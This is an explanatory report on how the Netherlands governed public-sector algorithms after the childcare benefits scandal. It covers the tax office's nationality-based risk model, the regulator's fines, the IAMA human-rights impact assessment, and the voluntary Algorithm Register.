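# Dutch algorithm governance after the benefits scandal: impact assessments, the Algorithm Register and the algorithm supervisor under the Rutte cabinets

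## From the benefits scandal to the promise of algorithm control, 2019 to January 2022

Between 2021 and 2023 the Dutch government introduced three measures to control the algorithms public bodies use: a questionnaire for assessing their effect on human rights, a public register in which authorities describe them, and a supervisor within the national privacy regulator. An algorithm here means a set of rules and instructions that a computer carries out, as defined in the government's overview, Digital Government's *Algorithms*. The measures followed the childcare benefits scandal (toeslagenaffaire), in which the tax administration wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud and claimed back money that many could not repay. A computer model had helped select applications for staff to examine, and for years it treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. The scandal brought down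 Prime Minister Mark Rutte's third cabinet in January 2021. His fourth took office a year later, promising to have algorithms checked.

Childcare benefit dates from 2005 and refunds part of what parents pay for registered care. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the refund at a third of the cost for high earners and up to 96% for low-income families. About 583,000 households receive it. The benefits office of the tax administration (Toeslagen) pays the money in advance and works out afterwards what each family was entitled to, so a mistake easily turns into a debt. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) dates the office's turn towards fighting fraud to 2011 in its July 2020 investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group brought people from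 Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names, gave them a little cash and kept the rest, reinforced this focus.

### How the model chose files

The office began using its risk-classification model in April 2013, for childcare and rent benefit. The fullest official account of the model is in the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament dated 26 November 2021 from Alexandra van Huffelen, then the state secretary (junior minister) responsible for benefits.

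Each month, before payment, the office's main system drafted a decision for every claimant. The model used each draft and some extra data, such as the number of people registered at the applicant's address, to score the risk that the draft contained an error from 0 to 1. The score was based on several dozen indicators, including income, existing benefit debts, whether the claimant had a partner, the number of children, and the distance between home and childcare. Staff had trained the model on thousands of applications that they had already judged correct or incorrect. Indicators that better separated the two groups received more weight. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

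Staff then checked the list by hand from the top, going as far as staffing allowed. According to the AP, they checked the hundred highest-scoring entries. They saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection.

The model was "self-learning" in that the office kept retraining it on new examples. Many of these were files the model had selected, which can entrench an error because a group that staff check more often also accounts for more of the mistakes they find. The office partly remedied this by adding some randomly drawn files over the years.

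The model included nationality as a yes-or-no indicator for Dutch citizenship. Van Huffelen said it was included because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in the experience of staff, applicants without Dutch nationality made mistakes more often. A "no" raised the score, but never enough on its own to put a file at the top. Someone with both Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch and scored the same as someone with only Dutch nationality. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. The office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it had stopped predicting errors, almost two years before the AP found it discriminatory.

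The Dutch Ministry of Finance found that the thousand highest scores for childcare benefit included a disproportionate number of city dwellers, people without Dutch nationality, single parents, and families with an income under €20,000, several children in childcare and many hours of care. Van Huffelen thought demography explained part of this, since poor families receive the largest benefits, but she could not rule out bias. She also conceded that the office had evaluated the model's technique and yield but had given too little thought to its purpose and overall results.

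Officials also used nationality in a way that had little to do with the model. A team set up in 2013 to fight organised fraud looked for people, often owners of childcare agencies, who arranged false claims. The AP found that staff ordered monthly counts of applicants by nationality, added nationality to the files of people connected to a fraud tip, and in 2014 requested data on all Ghanaian applicants in one case and all Bulgarian applicants in another. The team sometimes looked up risk scores to add detail to a tip, but the tax administration said the team did not use the model to choose its cases. Unlike the citizenship indicator, these searches could also affect people with a Dutch passport.

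### From a check to a debt

Accounts differ on the direct effect of being selected by the model. Amnesty International says benefit payments were immediately suspended. According to Van Huffelen, existing benefits continued and only requested increases were delayed, while new applicants could go without money for up to a few months. The AP describes a possible delay in paying the advance, which is closer to Van Huffelen's account. Even a delay could push a family into trouble, but the ruinous debts arose later, from people's decisions and the rules they applied.

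A staff member who suspected an error asked the parent for documents. If the parent did not send them, or the office lost or misfiled them, the office cut the benefit. Because the office read the law strictly, a family could lose its whole entitlement over a missing signature on the childcare contract or a personal contribution paid late or only in part. The office then claimed everything back at once. The sums easily reached tens of thousands of euros, and poorer families owed more because they had received more.

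Officials added rules of their own. According to Amnesty International's account of the parliamentary inquiry, parents whom staff had labelled as fraudsters and who had to repay more than €3,000 were automatically given a further label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from paying in instalments. Nobody looked into their individual cases. The office had adopted the threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. It also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it an incentive to recover money whether or not the accusation was right. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their jobs or homes, and marriages broke down.

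The evidence indicates that the model helped to determine who faced a check and disproportionately selected poor and non-Dutch parents. If staff had drawn the files by lot, the same recovery rules would still have ruined families, though probably a different mix of them. News reports have nevertheless tended to blame the software. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit*, for example, attributes the parents' situation to the introduction of an algorithm, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. The same article reports that by early 2024, 68,000 people had come forward and passed a first test, and the government had recognised just under half of them as victims.

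### The privacy regulator's findings and fines

The AP enforces the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It can demand documents, inspect premises and impose fines, but it can use these powers only on algorithms that process personal data. Its investigation of the benefits office began with a tip in April 2017. That July the tax administration told the AP that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not select people for checks by nationality. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that this information had been incorrect or incomplete.

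In July 2020 the AP concluded that the office had broken the law by keeping the second nationality of Dutch citizens on file, using nationality in the risk model, and using it in the search for organised fraud. It also judged the last two practices discriminatory. Privacy law requires "fair" processing, and the AP reasoned that a distinction by nationality without objective justification is unfair. The office could instead have checked what benefits law requires, which is that an applicant have Dutch nationality, EU nationality with a municipal registration, or a valid residence permit. The tax administration dated the citizenship indicator to 2013, but the AP could establish its use only from March 2016 because the office had not documented the model's earlier training.

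The office stopped running the model in November 2019, when it needed the staff for a backlog of objections and complaints. It shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it did not meet the GDPR's requirements. Management adopted the assessment of the model's privacy risks in March 2021, eight months after the shutdown.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) imposed the first fine on 25 November 2021 and made it public in December. Its decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), fined the minister of finance a total of €2.75 million. The AP set €750,000 for the stored second nationalities, the maximum in the normal category for such offences. For each of the two discriminatory uses, it moved up a category and set €1 million. It counted only the years from 2016 because it had no power to fine these violations before then. It also held the incorrect statements against the minister,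 who did not contest the findings. The AP estimated that hundreds of thousands of people, and possibly more than a million, had been affected to some degree.

A second, larger fine, of €3.7 million, followed in April 2022 for a different system, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), a blacklist on which the tax administration recorded suspicions of fraud. The list included 270,000 people, according to Associated Press (2022). *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), lists six violations and the fine for each. The largest fine, €1 million, was for keeping the list without a legal basis. Another €450,000 was for waiting more than a year to ask the internal privacy officer for advice on assessing the list's risks.

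### The fall of the cabinet

The affair had drawn wide attention in the press and parliament by 2019. A parliamentary committee of inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), on 17 December 2020, and Rutte offered the King his cabinet's resignation on 15 January 2021. In his resignation letter, published by the Dutch Ministry of General Affairs (2021), he acknowledged serious failings by the legislature, the ministries, the courts and the cabinet.

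Rutte (2021), in *Statement by Prime Minister Mark Rutte on the government’s resignation*, said that the rule of law should protect people from an all-powerful government and that "something went terribly wrong in that regard". His letter to parliament of the same day (Dutch Ministry of General Affairs, *Brief van de minister-president, minister van Algemene Zaken*, 2021) opens by calling the affair a "black page" in the history of Dutch government and expressing the cabinet's deep shame. He named harsh rules, biased conduct, a lack of humanity and ignored distress signals as causes. He had earlier said that he felt responsible but was not directly involved. In a debate reported by LINDA.nl, he said he was "directly responsible", as he was for everything under his leadership, and called the affair a stain on his premiership. He does not mention algorithms in any of these passages. Van Huffelen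 explained the model to parliament and later led digital policy in the next cabinet.

A Dutch cabinet that has resigned stays on as a caretaker (demissionair) until a new one takes office, and parliament can ask it to leave contested subjects alone. Rutte's third cabinet governed as a caretaker for almost a year. His fourth, sworn in on 10 January 2022, fell in July 2023 and stayed on as a caretaker until July 2024, so ministers who had already resigned were responsible for much of the work on algorithms.

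Parliament pressed the government mostly through motions, requests that it adopts by vote but that do not make law. In a motion from the debate on the inquiry on 19 January 2021, it asked for a plan by 1 March to clean up polluted data, risk models and the use of nationality throughout government, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2021). In October the government was still reporting on progress. Parliament would also use motions to request a register of algorithms.

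### Amnesty's demands

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* appeared on 26 October 2021. Amnesty had no access to the model and worked from the AP's findings, parliamentary papers and two rounds of correspondence with the government. It did not claim that the model caused all the harm. The AP had found discrimination by nationality, but Amnesty went further in its legal conclusion and found racial profiling, arguing that scoring people by citizenship assumed a link between ethnicity and crime. This finding is the more contestable part of the report, because the indicator could not distinguish between Dutch citizens of different origins. The criticism of secrecy is harder to dispute, since Van Huffelen confirmed a month later that staff did not know why a file had reached them.

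Amnesty made eight demands. It called on the government to compensate parents for the discrimination itself, keep "black box" systems (whose workings their users cannot see) out of high-risk fields such as fraud detection, and ban self-learning algorithms from public decisions with legal or other serious effects. It also wanted the government to explain to people the logic behind decisions about them, even where an official made the final decision, and to outlaw the use of nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them in risk scores for law enforcement. The remaining demands were a detailed public register of algorithms, independent human-rights oversight, and a mandatory, binding human-rights impact assessment at every stage from design to evaluation.

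The Dutch government and Amnesty still disagreed about nationality. The government held that fraud models may not use it unless there is an objective justification and the distinction is proportionate, an exception that Amnesty wanted to remove. The register, the oversight and the assessment did become part of policy in some form. A first version of the assessment, the IAMA, already existed when Amnesty published, but authorities did not have to use it.

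The report also led to some disclosure. The day after it came out, the Socialist Party MP Renske Leijten demanded that the government publish the selection system, and Van Huffelen responded with a letter and more than seventy attached documents. Her letter described a successor system that the office had just tried on 500 rent benefit applications. The new system used fixed signals, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession. Staff knew why they had received a file and told the applicant the reason.

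### The coalition's promise

On 15 December 2021 the parties forming Rutte's fourth cabinet published their coalition agreement. According to a Dutch Ministry of the Interior memo, *Nota t.b.v. inrichting algoritmetoezichthouder* (2022), the agreement committed the government to arranging for algorithms to be checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, and an algorithm supervisor would oversee this. The budget set aside €1 million for the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) in 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year from 2026.

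The promise to check algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness is the standard for judging the reforms, but it is a loose one. It does not specify which algorithms need checking, who checks them or what happens to an algorithm that fails. The supervisor is to oversee the checks, which need not mean carrying them out. The concerns about transparency and discrimination clearly correspond to the unexplained selections and the citizenship indicator in the scandal. Arbitrariness is harder to place, because its clearest example was the €3,000 threshold, an office rule that needed no computer model and that a promise about algorithms might not have covered.

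The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The act places its heavier duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems that authorities use to judge whether people are entitled to essential public benefits. A self-learning model that scores benefit applications would probably qualify as high-risk. Much of the simpler software that Dutch authorities use to select people for checks does not count as AI under the act, but the coalition's promise to check algorithms was not limited to AI.

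## The human-rights impact assessment, 2021 to 2026

The earliest of the three measures was a questionnaire, the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), which four researchers at Utrecht University wrote for the Interior Ministry in 2021. A public body that wants to build, buy or change an algorithm brings together people with different expertise, such as a lawyer, a data scientist and someone who knows the policy field. They discuss the questions and write down their answers, which help the public body decide whether to go ahead and later account for that choice. The IAMA can also be used for an algorithm already in use. It is broader than the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the GDPR already required for some uses of personal data, because it covers all human rights and also algorithms that use no personal data.

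### How the questionnaire works

The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), the English edition of the first version, has the same four parts as the Dutch original. In the first (8 questions), the team explains why it wants an algorithm by describing the problem, the objective, the public values involved and the legal basis. The second (23 questions) is about the data and the algorithm, including bias, accuracy and whether anyone can explain the results. The third (19 questions) covers what staff do with the output, what it means for citizens, and who checks the system afterwards. The fourth (7 questions) contains the human-rights assessment itself.

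That part follows the proportionality test that lawyers use to judge whether a government may restrict a right. The team first lists the rights the algorithm could affect. It must always consider equal treatment, data protection and the procedural rights needed to contest a decision. It then looks for specific legislation on each right. If a law such as the GDPR fully settles the matter, the team applies that law and needs no further steps for that right.

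Otherwise it grades the interference red, yellow or green. The closer the algorithm comes to the core of a right, the more serious the interference. In the ministry's example, which concerns freedom of movement during the Covid-19 pandemic, a full lockdown enforced with fines is red and a duty to inform the authorities about an event is green. The ministry concedes that no colour is objectively right, but a red grade requires much stronger justification in everything that follows.

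The team next restates its objectives and considers the evidence on whether the algorithm will achieve them, such as whether the system will still save money after the cost of building and auditing it, and how many people it will wrongly flag. It then considers whether the algorithm is necessary, or whether another method, perhaps one without a computer, could reach the same goal with less harm. If the team adds a safeguard, it repeats these steps with the safeguard in place. Finally, it weighs the objectives against the rights, because an effective and necessary algorithm may still do too much damage to be acceptable.

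The ministry uses a fictional algorithm that predicts social security fraud as an example. Officials would check some groups sooner than others, so the algorithm risks indirect discrimination by national origin, which the ministry grades red. The algorithm is judged effective and, with safeguards, necessary, but it fails the final weighing because the stigma for a protected group outweighs the benefits. A team that had honestly assessed the benefits office's risk model might well have reached the same conclusion.

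However, that answer would not have bound anyone. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes the IAMA as an aid to discussion rather than a pass-or-fail test. A bad outcome is a reason to change or stop the project, but a good one does not automatically justify going ahead. The organisation itself judges whether its answers are good enough.

### What happened when authorities used it

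The Interior Ministry commissioned two studies of the first version in practice. For the 2024 study, Utrecht University and the government's IT guild (Rijks ICT Gilde) guided 15 IAMA exercises and collected feedback. The participants, all volunteers, included eight municipal projects, two provinces, the military police and the tax administration. The ministry had wanted only municipalities, but too few applied, and it struggled to fill the places even after opening the project to other bodies.

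Sceptical participants were pleasantly surprised. They valued hearing how colleagues in other roles made decisions, and said they better understood why rights mattered. They also found the process slow. The standard format took five hours, which was ample for some cases but too short for others. Some organisations did not know whether their software counted as an algorithm, and many could not tell when an answer was sufficient. These findings are mostly about how people experienced guided sessions, and Straatman and Muis worked for the university that designed the questionnaire, which Muis had helped write. The study is therefore better evidence of practical problems than of success.

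Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, examined the completed forms. The ministry had invited dozens of organisations, and five supplied ten IAMAs between them, on systems ranging from simple decision trees to generative AI. Each IAMA had 57 questions, so there were 570 answers to score. An answer was "complete" if it covered every element of the question with a proper argument, "sufficient" if it covered the main elements briefly, and "incomplete" if it was missing, irrelevant or too vague.

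| Part of the IAMA | Questions | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 8 | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| Data and algorithm | 23 | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| Use | 19 | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| Human rights | 7 | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

Four of the ten IAMAs were of high quality. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. Three never made clear what problem the algorithm was meant to solve, so the team had little basis for judging later whether the algorithm was necessary. Some teams treated bias as a matter of data quality, although accurate data can also be biased. Several answered only "very open" when asked how open they could be about an algorithm.

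The most worrying weaknesses are in the human-rights part. Teams left the necessity test unfinished more often than any other, usually because they had not looked at alternatives. When asked about effects on citizens, they tended to consider effects on their own organisation instead. Most organisations had no human-rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist.

Yet in all five organisations the IAMA started an ethical discussion that had previously happened much less or not at all. Blijden and colleagues therefore warn against judging its value from the paperwork alone. Their scores measured only whether answers were consistent and addressed the question. They did not check the answers against the real algorithm, so a well-written IAMA could still be wrong. Ten forms from volunteers also cannot represent the whole government, and organisations that were confident in their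 work were probably more willing to share it. Neither study was designed to measure whether the IAMA prevented harm.

### Version 2

Utrecht University's second version appeared in February 2026, too late for Blijden and colleagues to assess. It addresses several known complaints. In *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) moved the long explanations into a separate guide and wrote different questions for self-learning models and fixed-rule algorithms. Teams must now state which people the algorithm may affect, how it could harm them, and whether they have a say or can opt out.

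The human-rights part now starts with a brainstorm, followed by legal research. The team goes further only if existing law and court rulings do not give a satisfactory answer. It then grades how serious the interference with human rights is and examines whether the algorithm is effective and necessary. If it finds the algorithm unreasonable, it is instructed to stop and go "back to the drawing board". Starting with the law saves work in clear cases but makes the result depend more on a lawyer who knows human rights, expertise that most of the organisations in the 2026 evaluation lacked.

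The weighing of interests has moved to a new fifth part. There the team lists what the algorithm would serve and what it would harm, and writes advice on whether to use it and under what conditions. The responsible official or politician then decides, and must consciously accept or reject any remaining risks. This links the outcome more clearly to the decision, but the advice is still not binding.

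The new version has about 70 numbered questions, so it is not obviously shorter than the first, although teams can skip many of them. Its scope remains broad, from simple rule-based algorithms to complex AI, according to the accompanying guide, Gerards, Muis and colleagues' *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026). Organisations do not have to redo assessments they made with the first version.

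### From all algorithms to new high-risk AI

On 5 April 2022 the lower house adopted a motion by two of its members, *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz, 2022). They asked the government to make the assessment compulsory before anyone uses an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to require publication where possible. They did not limit this to AI, high-risk systems or central government.

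Suppose a municipality sends an inspector to every welfare recipient who has moved house twice within a year and has a lodger. An official wrote the rule, and the computer only applies it. The motion covers this system because it selects people for a check. The AI Act may well not cover it, since the Act applies to systems that infer from their input how to produce a result. But the rule could still discriminate, for instance if people of one origin move or take in lodgers more often than others. The benefits office's trial system with fixed signals raises the same issue.

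The government's response was narrower from the start. In a 2022 letter, Van Huffelen suggested using the IAMA for central government systems with a high risk of violating human rights. She also said she would look into ways to halt an algorithm if nobody could establish that it did not discriminate. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, on carrying out the motion, the government announced an implementation framework that would advise public bodies on safeguards, a much weaker measure than the obligation parliament had requested.

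In June 2023 Dekker-Abdulaziz tried again, because public bodies were still making little use of the IAMA. Her new motion, *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023), asked for a compulsory IAMA for all new high-risk algorithms in central government. It passed with a large majority, according to the IT news site Computable. The request was narrower than in 2022, as it left out municipalities, existing systems and anything below high risk.

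Both points were later weakened. According to Straatman and colleagues, the cabinet first said that new high-risk AI "and algorithms" developed by the government must undergo a human-rights assessment. In a December 2025 letter from the Dutch Ministry of the Interior, E. van Marum, then the state secretary responsible for digital policy, told the Senate that central government had agreed in 2022 to assess new high-risk AI systems and could use the IAMA "or a comparable instrument". The municipality's lodger rule falls outside this commitment because it is local and probably not AI.

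The government has left the legal duty to the AI Act. An undated letter to the Senate, the Eerste Kamer, says that it wants to view the 2022 motion in connection with the act's new obligations. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using certain high-risk AI systems. They must describe:

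- the process in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- the groups of people it may affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the human oversight
- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

None of these items requires an authority to show that it needs the system or that no less intrusive method would work, though both points are central to the IAMA. A completed IAMA may largely serve as a FRIA, and version 2 marks the relevant questions with an icon, but an authority could meet the six requirements with a less thorough assessment.

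The FRIA was due to become compulsory in August 2026, but *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the date is now December 2027. Organisations will have to report their results to the AP, which has urged them to start practising and invited them to join a pilot using the European reporting template. Until December 2027, even a new high-risk AI system is subject only to the government's own commitment and existing privacy and equal-treatment law.

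### Should the assessment be binding?

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a campaign group, welcomed the 2022 motion and wanted the government to apply it as widely as possible. Its *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI* (2022) argues that authorities should assess every algorithm that evaluates people or makes decisions about them, whether or not they consider it high-risk, because even a small chance of a mistake about a person needs attention beforehand. ECNL also wants authorities always to publish the findings on impact, with some room for confidentiality. Amnesty International's demand for a binding assessment at every stage matters most for a model that staff keep retraining, as they did at the benefits office, because a single check before the first use could miss problems that arise later.

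The main practical objection is the workload. Participants in the 2024 study valued the IAMA but did not think they could complete a full one for every potentially high-risk algorithm. Straatman and colleagues also feared that organisations would treat a compulsory form as a formality. But an authority often cannot know that an algorithm is harmless until somebody has examined it, which weakens any duty that depends on a risk label. Both studies recommend a short preliminary scan to decide which algorithms need the full assessment. Making that scan compulsory for every algorithm used to assess people would preserve much of what ECNL wants with less work.

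The voluntary approach has clear drawbacks. Most of the organisations that Blijden and colleagues interviewed had no clear criterion for starting an IAMA and decided case by case. They were also very reluctant to share completed forms. The six privacy assessments that came with the ten IAMAs, which the law requires in some cases, were all reasonable to excellent. This suggests that a legal duty can help, but organisations also have more experience with privacy law and more guidance from regulators. Making the IAMA mandatory would therefore probably not be enough to fix its weakest part.

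Van Marum replied to the Senate that public bodies are themselves responsible for using algorithms properly. The ministry recommends the IAMA and encourages these bodies to publish the results in the Algorithm Register. It was also exploring a more binding assessment for specific types of algorithm, but first had to discuss this with other departments, government agencies and local authorities. Van Marum promised the Senate a decision before the end of 2026.

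## The Algorithm Register, 2022 to 2026

Parliament asked for a public register of government algorithms in two motions. Jesse Klaver, then leader of the green-left party GroenLinks, proposed the first after the benefits inquiry, and Laurens Dassen of the pro-European party Volt later asked the government to make the register compulsory. Van Huffelen, state secretary at the Interior Ministry, opened the Algorithm Register on 21 December 2022. In her letter to parliament that day, she linked it to the coalition's promise (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken, 2022). She argued that nobody can check algorithms for discrimination and arbitrariness unless the government is open about them, and that it was often still not open enough.

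### What an entry contains

Each government body describes the algorithms it uses and is responsible for the quality of its descriptions. All bodies fill in the same fields, so visitors can search across the whole government on one website. The ministry took the fields from sources including the Court of Audit's criteria for assessing algorithms, existing impact assessments and Amsterdam's older register. Bodies can type their descriptions into a web form or supply them from their own registers.

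Suppose the municipality that sends inspectors to welfare recipients with two recent moves and a lodger registered its rule. The entry would state the rule's purpose, to find incorrect benefits, and its impact, that a match can lead to a visit from an inspector. Under "data" it would list address histories and the number of people living at each address. Another field would explain how the algorithm works and could link to the source code. Under "trade-offs" (Afwegingen) the municipality would weigh the expected savings against the intrusion and the risk that the rule affects one group more than others. It would also list any assessments, such as an IAMA. A welfare recipient could ask why moving house twice suggests an error, but she could not find out whether the rule had selected her, because the register does not record individual decisions.

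The register's fields do not guarantee that public bodies will be frank about their algorithms. In June 2023 two MPs asked whether the register should show, for example, that nationality plays a part in the Foreign Ministry's risk estimates for visa applications. The state secretary agreed that entries should show which data an algorithm uses, in particular "special" personal data, and said the register had a field for this (Dekker-Abdulaziz, Azarkan and Van Huffelen, 2023). But nationality is not in itself one of the GDPR's special categories, and some bodies had left fields empty.

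Scholars had already disagreed about such registers after Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, welcomed them as a way to be open with residents about the AI that cities use. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen (2021) replied in *Dutch Comfort* that the two registers covered a limited number of systems and encouraged "ethics theater", making AI look ordinary despite the harm it had done in welfare.

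The early history of the national register gives both sides some support. In June 2023 the public broadcaster NOS used it to criticise the government for incomplete entries, the kind of outside scrutiny Floridi's supporters would hope for. But the register had only about 400 visitors a week. Its website also lists greater trust in government as its first goal, and an incomplete register could raise trust without giving people good reason for it.

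Van Huffelen called the register only a first step and expected further control from the algorithm supervisor, the AI Act and a framework for using algorithms responsibly. This is a fair answer to the complaint that a register is not enough, but it does not address the worry that the most harmful systems may never appear in it.

### Exceptions

At the launch, Van Huffelen allowed exceptions on legal or other justified grounds in areas such as criminal investigation, law enforcement, defence and intelligence. Renske Leijten wanted to end the blanket exception for law enforcement, where algorithms can have drastic consequences for people. Under her amended motion, an authority could withhold an algorithm only if publication would harm an investigation. It would have to give its reasons and still let the supervisor inspect the algorithm.

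The lower house adopted the motion on 4 April 2023. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023), two of the four coalition parties, D66 and the ChristenUnie, supported it, while Rutte's own party, the VVD, and the Christian Democrats voted against. Another motion that day would have obliged public bodies to register every high-risk algorithm, but it failed, and all four coalition parties opposed it. The house agreed unanimously that all public bodies should tell residents within two years which personal data and algorithms they use in decisions.

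More recently the government has defended secrecy mainly as a way to prevent fraud, since someone who knows what attracts a check could change their behaviour to avoid it. In a letter of November 2025, Van Marum wrote that a body may for this reason leave out an algorithm altogether, or only the indicators that people could manipulate, as long as it can justify the exception. This is closer to Leijten's request than a blanket exemption would be, but Van Marum did not say that the body must publish its reasons.

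The fraud argument is also stronger for some indicators than for others. If parents knew that many hours of childcare led to a check, some might report fewer hours. But hardly anyone can change nationality to escape a check, so the argument gives little reason to hide nationality, the indicator that the AP found discriminatory in the benefits model.

### The promised legal duty

Van Huffelen expected compulsory registration to begin in 2024 at the earliest, after a test of whether public bodies could carry it out. She first had to define which algorithms belonged in the register. She also wanted to wait for the AI Act, which would create a European database of high-risk AI systems, so that authorities would not face one set of rules after another. By July 2023 she had a working definition, which covered at least the high-risk AI systems in the draft act, and she aimed to have all of these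 in the register in 2025.

No law followed, and in September 2025 Van Marum told the lower house that he did not think the time was right for a statutory duty (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken, 2025). He relied instead on agreements with the ministries and on better internal control. Yet in January 2026 visitors to the register's website could still read that publication was voluntary but "that obligation is coming".

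The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's July letter, *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), sets out the government's latest plan, which is for central government to register its risk-selection algorithms by the end of 2026. The plan is a commitment to parliament, but as of December 2026 no Dutch law requires a public body to put its algorithms in the register.

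### How full is the register?

The register has grown without such a law, from 123 entries in July 2023 to more than 235 that December, 675 at the start of 2025 and 1,000 in September 2025. But a body may describe several algorithms in one entry, and nobody has a reliable total to compare these numbers with. In 2023 Van Huffelen admitted that she did not know how many high-risk algorithms central government used.

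In 2025 parliament adopted a motion by the MP Jesse Six Dijkstra asking every ministry for a plan to register its "impactful" algorithms. The government's guidelines for the register sort algorithms into four categories. Category A covers high-risk AI systems as defined in the AI Act, and category B covers other algorithms that affect people or organisations. Category C covers algorithms that bodies may publish for other reasons, such as openness, and category D covers those that fall under an exception.

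The Ministerie van Financiën (2025), the finance ministry, reported the following figures in June 2025.

| Organisation | High-risk (A) | Impactful (B) | Entries published | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax administration | 0 | 84 | 35 | 2025 |
| Customs | 0 | 48 | 48 | Done |
| Benefits office | 0 | 26 | 5 | 2026 |
| Ministry's policy department | 0 | 8 | 10 | 2025 |

The policy department had more entries in the register than it had impactful algorithms because it also publishes category C algorithms. The benefits office, where the scandal began, was furthest behind. The ministry blamed new algorithms under development and a staff shortage.

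The first column matters most for the legal duty. These organisations had 166 impactful algorithms in total and classified none of them as high-risk AI systems. A duty that followed the AI Act's definition would have covered none of them. Waiting for the act may have spared authorities some duplicate paperwork, but the act requires registration of far fewer algorithms than parliament wanted to make public.

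Other ministries' progress varied widely. Dick Schoof, who succeeded Rutte as prime minister in July 2024, reported that his own ministry had one entry in the register. According to Schoof (2025), staff completed an inventory in 2024, assessed each algorithm's impact, and identified one as impactful and none as high-risk, so he saw no need for a plan. A single entry is plausible for a small ministry that takes few decisions about individual citizens, but readers have to trust the inventory because the letter does not list the algorithms that staff judged to have little impact.

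The Ministry of Economic Affairs (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025) counted 19 entries in August 2025. By the end of that year, it wanted each of its organisations to have finished its inventory, published all high-risk systems and published at least one impactful algorithm, if it had any. It wanted the rest in the register by March 2026. The ministry warned that ICT specialists were scarce and that organisations also needed them to modernise old systems. The market regulator ACM, which falls under the ministry, had no high-risk or impactful algorithms but planned to publish another 10 to 20 to show that it used data responsibly.

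Some authorities had put more effort into the texts of their register entries. Since 2023, a project group at the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the justice ministry, had been helping organisations describe their algorithms in language that most citizens can understand. The number of algorithms an organisation reports also changes for reasons unrelated to openness. The Ministerie van Sociale Zaken, the social affairs ministry, reported that one of its agencies had 16 impactful algorithms, down from the 25 it had reported a year earlier, partly because the agency had stopped providing a service.

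### What the auditors found

Organisations write their own register entries, whereas the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examines the algorithms themselves. It tested nine government algorithms for its May 2022 report, *Algoritmes getoetst*, and only three met all its criteria, Computable reported. The problems with the other six ranged from poor checks on performance or effects to bias, possible data leaks and unauthorised access. Algorithms used by the police, the justice ministry's migration department and the national agency for identity data all fell short in several respects.

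The auditors recommended checking for bias throughout an algorithm's design and use, and properly securing algorithms and their data. A register entry could mention these safeguards but could not show whether they worked. The audit provides much stronger evidence about each algorithm it covers, but it covers very few.

In *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations and found only 5% of them in the register. Registration was voluntary and many AI systems have little effect on citizens, so the missing systems were not necessarily illegal or important. Still, their absence made the register a poor guide to where central government used AI.

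Van Marum then asked the Central Government Audit Service (ADR), the government's internal auditor, to examine the quality and completeness of the entries. The ADR's findings came out in October 2026. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an article on a news site for municipalities, the auditors checked 37 entries from ten central government organisations. The organisations had almost always completed the administrative fields correctly. The fields about substance mostly departed from the publication standard:

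- The field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of the entries.
- Under "trade-offs", organisations listed almost nothing but advantages.
- Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

Readers cannot tell from an empty field whether anyone did an assessment. The one-sided trade-offs are harder to excuse, because the field is meant to make an organisation admit how its algorithm might harm people. In user research by the Algoritmeregister team, the suggested improvements had already included fewer empty and badly completed fields, and respondents had named the number and quality of entries among the biggest challenges.

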